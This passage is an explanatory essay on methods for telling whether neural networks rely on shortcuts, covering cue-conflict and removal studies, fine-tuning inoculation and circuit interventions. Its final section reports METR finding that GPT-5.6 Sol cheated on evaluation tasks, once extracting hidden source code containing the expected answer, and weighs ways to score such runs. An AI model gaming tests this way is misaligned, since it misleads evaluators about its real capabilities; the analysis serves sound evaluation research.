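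In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed each feature instead. Smoothing away the texture left a standard network with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them, which destroys the shape of an object's parts, left it with only 28%. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

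These results don't strictly contradict each other. A cue-conflict test shows which of two conflicting features a network follows, but the network could still depend heavily on a feature it usually doesn't follow in a conflict. The removal results are also limited, because shuffling may do more damage to a picture than smoothing does. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures, which shows that the pictures were still recognisable but not that the two changes were equally severe.

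Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a change is then

1 − *J*(after) / *J*(before),

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from distorting the shapes. This points back to texture. However, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion, which may explain part of the difference, and they accept that their result depends on the measurements they chose.

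Conflicting cues can also make a picture unrecognisable. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that networks free to choose any label for the 2019 pictures named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The usual score doesn't show this because it is only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. The first network has hardly recognised anything, so its score is poor evidence about its strategy.

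The best protection against misreading a failure is to check that a system without the shortcut can pass the test, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Without this check, a failure is much weaker evidence that a system has only the shortcut. If the altered pictures were so odd that networks with a genuine strategy passed only half the time, failing both tests in the calculation would put the probability of "shortcut only" at 64% instead of 90%, and of "both" at 34% instead of 9.5%.

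### Retraining on a few cases

Another approach, proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), is to retrain a model on a small number of the cases it fails, then measure its scores on new cases of that kind and on the original test. If it now does well on both, the original training data were probably too uniform. If neither score changes, the model itself is probably at fault. If the original score falls, the model may have learned something from the new cases that conflicts with the old task.

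Liu and colleagues tried this on models that judge whether one sentence implies another. Adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence made the models much less accurate, because they treated negation as a sign of contradiction. After training on only 100 such examples, one model recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on the original test. Training on misspelt sentences hardly improved accuracy on misspelt sentences.

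The quick recovery is good evidence that the model could already handle many of the underlying sentences, because 100 examples are far too few to teach the whole task. This favours narrowing. But the added phrase was always the same, so the model may have learned to ignore it and still treat "not" as a cue elsewhere.

Practice can also teach a new shortcut. On questions about quantities, 100 examples removed the whole gap, although nobody would expect a model to learn arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of these questions correctly. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and for 95% of those the right answer was "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. The model's accuracy on the original test also fell substantially.

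Later work had similar problems. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) retrained a table question-answering model on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model improved on altered tables but got worse on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addressed the suspicion that such retraining fits a model to quirks of the altered examples, and proposed changes to the method for question answering.

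A useful control would give the same practice to a model that had never learned the task. If it did equally well, the practice cases must have taught both models what they needed, and the recovery would be weak evidence of what the first model knew beforehand. The amount of practice also matters. McCoy and colleagues fixed BERT's failures on HANS with so many extra pairs that it is hard to tell whether the practice revealed an ability or created one.

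### Changing the inside of the network

Researchers can also change the network instead of the question. They can switch parts of it off, which helped the addition network but damaged BERT's genuine strategy, or they can replace the activity of some parts with activity recorded while the network processed a different question.

Changing a network's internal state can be as unnatural as editing a picture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often put networks into states outside their normal range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate circuits that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that these circuits can produce the behaviour the researcher hoped for, and that in a real network nobody knows beforehand which interventions worked for the right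 reason. An intervention could therefore seem to reveal a genuine strategy that the network never normally uses.

A circuit found on some questions may also work poorly on others. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave three models different versions of the same tasks. One task was to read a list of which object was in which box, then name the object in a given box. In one model, the circuit for the first object on the list reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer when the question was about that object, but only 27% when it was about the eighth. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions did both circuits work on each other's version. In another 86, only one circuit did, which might mean that one mechanism includes the other.

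Rai and colleagues also ran their search on mixtures of two unrelated tasks. It returned a single circuit that worked well on both, although most of its parts came from two different mechanisms. The same could presumably happen with a shortcut and a genuine strategy, so a circuit that reproduces a model's right answers may combine the two.

Different circuits don't always mean different strategies. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models copy a repeated sequence. The circuits they found for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other's words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of the performance. Their tests did detect a real difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules. So to find out whether a genuine strategy operates when a cue is misleading, researchers should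 test its circuit on those cases rather than just compare circuit diagrams.

When a circuit stays inactive, the evidence can be quite strong. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums such as 44 + 22 in figures and in words. The median model got 87.4% right in figures, but 36.4% in English words and 6.8% in Italian. When a model was given a sum in words and hardly used its circuit for figures, it almost always got the sum wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

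This supports "the model can't apply its method here" more than "the model will get this right". But de Varda and colleagues didn't establish what the circuits calculate, and the model's uncertainty about its answer predicted success at least as well.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Sometimes a shortcut gives a model the right answer but hides what the model could have done without it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

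The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for judging whether the model did the task as instructed, but less sense for measuring what the model could do. A student who copies the answer from the teacher's desk may be unable to solve the problem, or may have found copying quicker. Once she has the answer, she has no reason to try the problem, so her copying doesn't show whether she could have solved it.

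Counting the runs as successes makes the opposite mistake, since it credits the model with work that somebody else did. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It could also make the model look more capable than it is, if the model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

A better test would be to block the exploit and run the task again, which amounts to a cue-removed test. If the model then succeeded by legitimate means, the earlier cheating would no longer be a reason to doubt that it could do the task. If it failed repeatedly, with enough time to finish and the task otherwise unchanged, the testers would have much better grounds for saying that it couldn't. In either case, they would have to check that it hadn't found another exploit.
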